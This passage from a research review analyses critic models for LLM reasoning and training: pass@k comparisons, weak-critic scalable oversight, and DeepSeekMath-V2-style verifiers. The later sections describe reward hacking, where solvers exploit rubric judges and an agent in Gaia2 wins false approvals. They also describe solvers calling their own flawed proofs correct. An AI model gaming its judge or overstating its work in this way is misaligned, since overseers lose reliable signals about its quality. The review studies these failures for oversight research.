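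At inference, the extra model calls that a critic requires could explain all of its effect on pass@k. With five attempts per MATH question, Xi and colleagues' solver found at least one right answer for 35.0% of questions without the critic and 47.4% with it. But five attempts with the critic take 15 calls, and the study doesn't report pass@15 without it. Going from one sample to five without the critic raised the figure from 17.2% to 35.0%. If it kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, 15 samples would reach about 47%. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it leaves the critic no clear advantage. Matching the number of calls matters more for pass@k than for voting, where extra samples added little, because each extra sample is another chance to find a right answer.

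The solvers trained on MATH alone can be compared without extrapolation. Ten "self-talk" answers, in which the model criticises its own steps as it writes, included a right answer for 54.5% of questions and took 10 calls. Five chains with the separate critic included one for 49.2% and took 15 calls. Self-talk answers are longer, which narrows the difference, but the separate critic still doesn't come out ahead. The critic did beat trained self-correction, which reached 46.6% with ten answers and 20 calls.

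### Many critiques or many revisions

If the diversity of critiques helps the solver explore, several different critiques of a failed solution should work better than several revisions based on the same critique. Xi and colleagues tested this in their self-training loop. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training, in percent.

| Samples per question | GSM8K, many critiques | GSM8K, many revisions | MATH, many critiques | MATH, many revisions |
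|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 28.0 | 27.7 |
| 10 | 75.4 | 73.8 | 31.3 | 31.6 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that performance falls when a model revises repeatedly from one critique, and they call diverse critiques crucial. On GSM8K, sampling many critiques beat sampling many revisions from one critique at every sample count, and the lead grew with the number of samples. On MATH, the two methods tied with three samples, and many revisions did slightly better with ten, 31.6% to 31.3%.

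These differences are small given the size of the tests. GSM8K has about 1,320 test questions, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The largest difference in the table is 1.6 points. On the 5,000 MATH questions, the standard error is about 0.65 points and no difference exceeds 0.3. The results suggest a modest benefit from diverse critiques on GSM8K and none on the harder MATH benchmark, where new ideas should matter most.

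Reusing one critique for four revisions also takes fewer model calls, five instead of the eight needed for four critiques with one revision each. If both versions wrote the same number of revisions, a developer working on problems like those in MATH could save more than a third of these calls without losing accuracy.

### Why high entropy can mislead

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat whatever has worked, which lowers its entropy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, entropy under GRPO dropped sharply at the start and kept falling to near zero. Under Dr. GRPO it held up for about 50 steps, then came close to zero after step 150. Under Critique-GRPO it generally stayed higher, with peaks during the first 200 steps and a decline afterwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute the peaks to revisions that differ greatly from the solver's first answers, and the decline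 to the solver absorbing those revisions.

GOLF had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. On open-ended requests, entropy collapsed early under the GRPO baseline. With GOLF, entropy levelled off much higher and surged repeatedly during training.

Higher entropy coincided with better scores in these comparisons, but high entropy alone doesn't show that the solver explored well. Training on unfamiliar text can make a model less certain regardless of the text's quality. In Zhang and colleagues' test with misleading critiques, for example, entropy rose sharply while performance fell.

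Zhang and colleagues found a milder case with Qwen3-8B. When a weaker model wrote the revisions, entropy was higher than when Qwen3-8B criticised and revised its own answers, but the average score was lower, at 65.6% against 68.1%. They conclude that the quality of what a model explores matters more than the amount.

### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

Pass@k at large k is a better test than entropy because it credits only correct answers. It can also detect a loss that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. In this invented example, a model attempts one easy and one hard question before and after training.

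| | Success on the easy question | Success on the hard question | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training more than doubles the model's accuracy but removes its only chance on the hard question.

In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models wrote 128 answers to each GSM8K question, judged each one, and trained on those they accepted. After two or three rounds, filtering answers by the model's own verdicts hardly improved accuracy any more, for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the 7B model, pass@k rose from round to round when k was small but fell when k was large. The same happened on MATH.

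Researchers suggest that a model can't recognise rare correct answers. Suppose 10% of its answers to a question are correct, and it approves 30% of those but 60% of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones are more familiar. If each round of training taught it to reproduce exactly the answers it approved, the share of correct answers would fall from 10% to 5%, then 3%, then 1%.

The judging method affected how quickly this happened. When a model scored answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", filtering stopped helping after one round, and accuracy on individual questions moved towards 0% or 100%. When the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, accuracy on most questions changed only slightly, and improvement lasted longer.

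Critic-in-the-loop training and Critique-GRPO both use an answer key, which never rejects a correct answer for being rare. This removes one cause of lost diversity but doesn't guarantee that a model stays diverse, since self-training can still end up with too many easy questions and too few hard ones.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute about this. It compared models before and after training with rewards for correct answers. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with many. The paper concludes that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, while distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

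In their March 2026 paper on GOLF, Huang and colleagues still cite this limit as a reason to give the solver outside feedback, but their results suggest that training with feedback can overcome it. On AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, Qwen3-8B trained with GOLF had a higher pass@k than both the original model and the version trained with GRPO for every k from 1 to 128, and its lead grew with k. Zhang and colleagues report a similar result up to k = 256 on AIME 2024 and 2025, with Qwen3-8B as its own critic.

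These results are evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning narrows a model, but they don't refute Yue and colleagues, who studied training with rewards alone. GOLF and Critique-GRPO also train on successful revisions that the solver wrote with extra information. Huang and colleagues also started from a different model, Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, and they ran it with its long reasoning mode switched off. Some of the gain at large k may therefore have come from recovering abilities the model already had.

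The results are also weak evidence for critics in particular. In mathematics, GOLF's feedback was only the correct answer, and its solver got extra tries. Zhang and colleagues' self-critic also saw the correct answers. Their largest reported gains over GRPO on AIME 2024 came at k between 1 and 4, which looks more like higher accuracy than a wider range of solvable problems.

At large k, lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. An untrained model with very varied answers could benefit from this on problems it can't solve. Checking the reasoning behind the rare successes would help settle the dispute, since both sides rely on pass@k.

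Xi and colleagues' results show no narrowing of solutions with five attempts per question (k = 5). Given five attempts at the MATH questions it had missed with a single answer, the original solver solved about 21%. It solved 23% of the same questions after ordinary self-training and 29% after training with the critic. But in *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues saw narrowing only at large k, so pass@5 could easily have missed it.

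### Counting methods

*Refining Over Resampling* comes closest to measuring distinct methods. It groups sampled solutions by their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. On AIME 2024, increasing the number of samples per question from 2 to 32 only doubled the average number of clusters, from about 1.2 to about 2.5. The trend on AIME 2025 was similar.

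The paper also points out that the number of clusters per sample tends towards zero, but this would happen on any question with a finite number of methods, even if the model found them all. Clusters also don't correspond exactly to methods, since a correct solution and a failed one can follow the same plan, and the same plan can be worded in different ways. The clusters describe the first attempts, before any critique, so they show how little variety plain sampling produces, not how much a critic adds.

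A critic could also reduce the number of methods a solver uses. In Zhang and colleagues' problem about a sphere inside a cone, GPT-4o's critique recommends the formula for the radius of a circle inscribed in a triangle. A shorter solution starts with the line from a base corner of the triangle to the centre of the circle, which halves the base angle. The tangent of the half-angle is the sphere's radius divided by the cone's, or 1/2, and the answer, 7/25, follows in two lines. If the critiques of eight failed attempts all recommend the same formula, the solver may produce eight correct revisions that use one method. Coverage would rise, but pass@k and entropy might not show that the other method had disappeared.

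## Weak critics and tasks without an answer key

Most of the critics described so far were larger than the solver, learned from a stronger model, or worked with an answer key. A developer supervising the strongest available model can use only people and weaker models, and tasks such as research proofs or medical advice have no answer key. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Critics can solve it only if a weak critic can improve a stronger solver, and if training still works when the critic also decides what counts as correct.

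*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, by Jin, Li and colleagues, gives reasons for optimism about weak critics. Labeling an answer right or wrong requires knowing which it is. A critic can be useful without that knowledge, for example by pointing out that a proof never checks a boundary case or that an answer ignores one of the conditions. The stronger model can then use its own knowledge to correct the work. But the advice mustn't be misleading, and a critic that can't solve the problem may fail to detect when it is.

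### A 3B critic for solvers of up to 14B

In 2024, Xi and colleagues found that a 3B critic helped Qwen2.5 solvers of up to 14B parameters. The critic helped more when they used an answer key to give it only wrong solutions.

The break-even formula shows why an answer key matters more as the solver gets stronger. Suppose a critic fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of correct ones. A solver with 40% accuracy gains 12 points with a key and 10 without. A solver with 80% accuracy gains 4 points with a key and none without, because it has twice as many correct answers for the critic to break and a third as many wrong ones to fix.

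The experiment isn't a clean test of weak supervision. The 3B critic had learned from critiques that GPT-4o wrote with hints about the errors, so it may have passed on knowledge that a weak supervisor wouldn't have.

*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) also used small models to guide larger ones, though the small models supplied only mistakes. It collected wrong solutions from Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 7B parameters and put GPT-4o-mini's critiques of a few of them in a larger model's prompt before that model solved a new problem. It relies on small and large models of the same family making similar kinds of mistakes. On MATH, the 32B model's accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 55.3% with five worked examples in the prompt instead. A vote of seven answers reached 58.6% and used 44% more tokens.

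### What a weak critic adds at inference

Jin and colleagues used critics that were weaker than the models they criticised and had no answer key. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8B parameters, criticised the 14B Phi-4 on GPQA and on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions about wording and format.

On AIME, the small model alone solved 40.0% of the problems on its first attempt. One round of its criticism raised the larger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two problems. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, or about three questions. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. On IFEval, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

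The paper also reports pass@k for up to 16 chains, alongside the same number of plain samples. But each chain takes two calls to the strong model, one to solve the problem and one to revise. The next table therefore compares chains and plain samples at equal numbers of strong-model calls, leaving out the critic calls, which use less compute. It shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct final answer.

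| Calls to the strong model | AIME, plain samples | AIME, chains | GPQA, plain samples | GPQA, chains | IFEval, plain samples | IFEval, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.7 | 75.0 | 62.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| 4 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 66.7 | 72.3 | 79.7 |
| 8 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 75.5 | 84.6 |
| 16 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 77.8 | 88.1 |

On AIME, the critic never does better, and eight chains solved one problem fewer than 16 plain samples. On GPQA, it leads only in the last row. That lead means little, because each question has four options. Random guessing would find the right one at least once in eight tries on 90% of the questions, more than either method achieved. A critique that merely made the solver switch options would therefore raise pass@8.

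The IFEval gain is large at every budget. A weak model can often detect that a response is too long or lacks a required word, even if it couldn't have written a better one. But the strong model might have found the same faults by rereading its own response, and the experiment doesn't test revision without a critique.

To test whether the quality of a critique matters, Jin and colleagues had Phi-4 use a single critique to revise all its answers to a question. Where possible, they took the "best" critique from a chain that had corrected a wrong answer and the "worst" from a chain that had made a correct answer wrong. The table gives pass@16 in percent.

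| Critique | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| A separate critique of each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| The best critique for all answers | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| A random critique for all answers | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| The worst critique for all answers | 83.3 | 88.0 |

The paper concludes that good critiques carry over to other answers to the same question. They might identify a common error, but they might also name the right option, which would help with any answer. The best critique also had a built-in advantage, since the researchers chose it because it had already led to a correct revision.

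With only one chain, there is only one critique to choose from, so all the conditions should give the same result. They nearly do on GPQA, but on IFEval accuracy ranges from 68.3% with the "worst" critique to 73.8% with the "best", a difference the paper doesn't explain. The gaps of two or three points between conditions on IFEval are therefore hard to interpret.

### Training on weak critiques

Jin and colleagues then used weak critiques to train the strong model, with a method they call on-policy critique distillation. In each round, the strong model writes eight answers to every question, the weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises the answer. A critique stays in the data if the revision is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

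The revision has then served its purpose, and the method discards it. Training returns to the original answer y and asks how the strong model would have predicted each token if it had already read the critique f. The loss for one answer to question x is

Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the text before token t and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The version with the critique in its prompt stays frozen and acts as the teacher. The version without it learns to match the teacher's predictions.

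Suppose that after a faulty step the model continues with "so" 80% of the time and "but" 20% of the time, and the critique changes these probabilities to 30% and 70%. The loss at that point is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. The loss is zero wherever the critique leaves the probabilities unchanged. SDPO also rescores old answers with feedback in the prompt, but here the feedback comes from a weaker model and has to pass a filter.

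After each round, the strong model writes new answers and the weak model criticises them, so the criticism stays relevant as the strong model's mistakes change.

The filter is the main weakness of the experiment as a test of oversight, because it uses correct answers to decide which critiques to keep. Training therefore depends on reliable labels, although the paper presents the method as a way to supervise models when such labels are unavailable. With four options per question, a revision can also pass by luck. And the filter doesn't require the original answer to be wrong, so a critique can pass just because the solver kept a correct answer.

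In the science experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base criticised Qwen3-4B-Base on 129 GPQA questions, and another 121 questions served as the test. The 4B model's average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The gain at the peak is about five questions, and it is overstated because the peak is the highest of ten scores on the same questions. The paper reports the 42.7% together with a pass@8 of 76.9%, but the pass@8 comes from the last round, when most of the gain in average accuracy had disappeared.

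The result was more stable for instruction following. Phi-4's average on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. This gain of 7.1 points is about two thirds of what one round of weak criticism had added at inference, and the trained model gets it without a critic or a second call.

Zhang and colleagues tested another kind of weak supervision with Critique-GRPO. Qwen3-8B learned from revisions of its failed answers written by a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which is the same model before its training in reasoning. Qwen3-8B then averaged 65.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 63.8% when trained with GRPO. When it revised its own answers with the same feedback, it averaged 66.3%, only 0.7 points higher than with the weaker reviser.

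But the feedback included the correct answer, and the weaker model didn't write it. The 1.8-point gain over GRPO is also fragile. Three more correct answers on AIME and one on AMC account for 1.6 of those points, and scores on the three larger mathematics benchmarks fell slightly.

### When the critic replaces the answer key

Training uses an answer key to withhold correct solutions from the critic, discard revisions that are still wrong and compute the rewards for GRPO. Without a key, all three steps depend on the critic's verdict.

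In the earlier self-training example, the solver attempts each of 200 questions ten times. It gets the 100 easy questions right 90% of the time and the 100 hard ones right 2% of the time. Suppose a critic now chooses the training data, and it correctly judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones.

| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
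|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 810 | 10 | 1% |
| Hard | 18 | 98 | 84% |

Hard questions now supply 12% of the data, compared with 2% when an answer key was used. Most of the added solutions are wrong, but a developer who looked only at the mix of questions would think the critic had reduced tail narrowing.

A critic's random mistakes mostly add noise, but a consistent preference does more damage because the solver can learn to satisfy it. If a critic tends to approve long solutions, the solver gets more reward for writing them, and they become more common with every update. The critic's error rate then rises during training, even though the critic hasn't changed, because the solver writes more of the answers that the critic misjudges.

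GRPO amplifies a critic's false approvals on hard questions. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the critic approves one, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, the same as if it were correct. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted bad habits in a small model and found that it learned to exploit its judge only on hard questions, while a model without planted habits didn't exploit the judge at all.

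### Models that learned to please a judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this without planting anything. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with a checklist of what a good response should contain. The reward came from a language model that marked responses against the checklist, GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models marked the same responses, but its marks had no effect on training.

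Every 25 steps, the researchers took the checklist items the solver had just begun to get credit for and measured the share that the whole panel judged unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

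The panel can be wrong too, so an outside test is useful. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the solver trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the solver trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a requirement, when it implied something without stating it, or when it was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A critic checking a proof could make similar mistakes, such as accepting a step because the right theorem appears in it.

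Training with a more accurate judge didn't make up for a bad checklist. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, strong judges preferred the trained model only when they used the checklist, and otherwise preferred the original model. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the checklists mostly rewarded including things.

Most such studies have to use another model's judgments in place of the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features of the situation. The solver has to explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, the program can check them all and determine exactly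 which features made the difference.

The researchers trained 4B models for 150 steps with the exact reward and with several flawed versions of it. Before training, explanations scored 0.731 on rules held out from training. The exact reward raised this to an average of 0.871. One flawed reward checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize naming irrelevant ones. The model trained with it learned to name eight features when three were enough. Its score by the flawed reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667.

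Rewarding only the right decision also failed, though less dramatically. The model already got nearly every decision right, so 137 of the 150 steps gave it nothing to learn from, and its explanations ended slightly worse than they began. Similarly, a reward for correct verdicts may stop improving a critic's explanations once its verdicts are right.

In the same study, however, training with a language model as the judge went about as well as training with the exact reward. Flaws that rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher did little harm. The damage from an imperfect judge therefore depends on whether it overrates something that the solver can easily produce more of.

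Researchers can sometimes repair such a flaw once they notice it. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during reinforcement learning to get false approvals from its judge. The researchers stopped this by adding another check. Such flaws are harder to notice when nobody can verify the answers.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its critic

Proofs are the main case in mathematics where an answer key doesn't help. Many have no final answer to check against a key, and when there is one, a flawed argument can still reach it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that trains a critic to take the key's place.

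The critic, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws and gives a score. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 means fatally flawed. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs by hand. The verifier then trained on the reward

R = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's. (A second factor enforces the required format.)

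This reward covers only the score. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 and justify it with a flaw that doesn't exist, without losing any reward. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a second model on those grades. This meta-verifier checks whether the stated flaws are real and justify the score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by its grade. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured this improvement and also helped set the reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly rather than writing better criticisms.

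The solver then trains with the verifier's score as its reward. Shao and colleagues noticed that a solver asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore reward honest assessment as well:

R = 0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (quality of the self-assessment).

The quality term multiplies the accuracy of the solver's own score by the meta-verifier's grade for its reasons. If that grade is perfect whenever the solver's score is right, the possible rewards include:

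| Proof | Solver's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

The solver gets the highest reward by finding and repairing its mistakes before it submits the proof. If it can't repair them, it still gets a higher reward by admitting them.

As the solver improves, its errors become harder to see, and the verifier needs new training data. Mathematicians would be slow to label every proof, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to a person.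 The last two rounds of training needed no human labels, and the team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

The procedure assumes that enough attempts will find any real flaw, which is true only of flaws the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 will miss it about once in 850 cases. A flaw the verifier never detects always results in a label of 1, and the next verifier learns from that label to approve it.

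For very hard problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It pairs each of the best proofs with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report flaws, and writes one revision for each proof-analysis pair. This repeats for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results, and their grades are much better evidence than the verifier's own scores. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

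So critics without an answer key can support training at a high level. But this isn't supervision by a weak critic, because the same model wrote and checked the proofs in the final search, and its training began with expert labels.

### Proof systems in 2026

Later systems kept the cycle of writing, checking and revising. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) runs it on a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters. *Aletheia*, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, has a separate part for each step. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten research problems in the FirstProof test.

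The most detailed measurements come from a system that competed officially in the 2026 IMO, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550B model, without formal proof checking or other tools. It writes 384 proofs per problem, and two of the versions each judge every proof eight times. It accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are perfect. Otherwise, it uses the critiques to revise the most promising proofs, for up to eight rounds.

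The researchers tested this rule on 300 proofs, using scores from a jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) as the reference.

| Perfect judgments required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Rejecting four fifths of the correct proofs was tolerable because a rejected proof stays in the pool and can still be revised or submitted, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends the search. Using two versions of the model as judges helped because they caught different errors. One version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other rejected six of those.

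One of the remaining two would have passed at any threshold, because all three versions of Nemotron gave it a perfect score every time. The jury gave it 0 out of 7, and a counterexample shows that its conclusion is false.

At the competition, the outside jury missed some of the same errors as the solver. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal threshold, but its own judges and the outside jury had both estimated about 32. The difference came from two problems on which the models gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded each proof only one point. A critic from another company can catch some errors that a model misses in its own work, but it doesn't replace an independent check.

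The same study offers some evidence on whether critique and revision beat fresh attempts for a strong model with no answer key. On 30 development problems, the jury gave 135 points to one version's best proofs from 128 attempts per problem. Doubling the attempts raised the score to 139. A search that started with 128 attempts and then revised for up to seven more rounds scored 180. In the longest searches, the model wrote 1,024 proofs per problem. If each further doubling also added four points, that many fresh attempts would score about 147.

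This is a crude extrapolation, and the two searches used different rules for accepting a proof. The study also doesn't test revision without critiques, so the solver may have needed only its old proofs and a way to rank them. Still, the gap is large, and the critic had no privileged information and was no stronger than the solver.

When a system builds a long argument from smaller claims, approving a false claim does more harm because later steps may depend on it. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), two such systems, *Danus* and *Ansatz*, accept intermediate claims after review by a language model.

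Other systems use Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, as something close to an answer key. *Magenta* (2026) counts a solution as complete only if a formal version passes Lean. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean in training, where it labels ordinary written proofs with the help of formal versions and then trains a critic on those labels to judge written proofs. Lean can't check whether the formal proof makes the same argument as the written one, so both systems use a language model to judge that.
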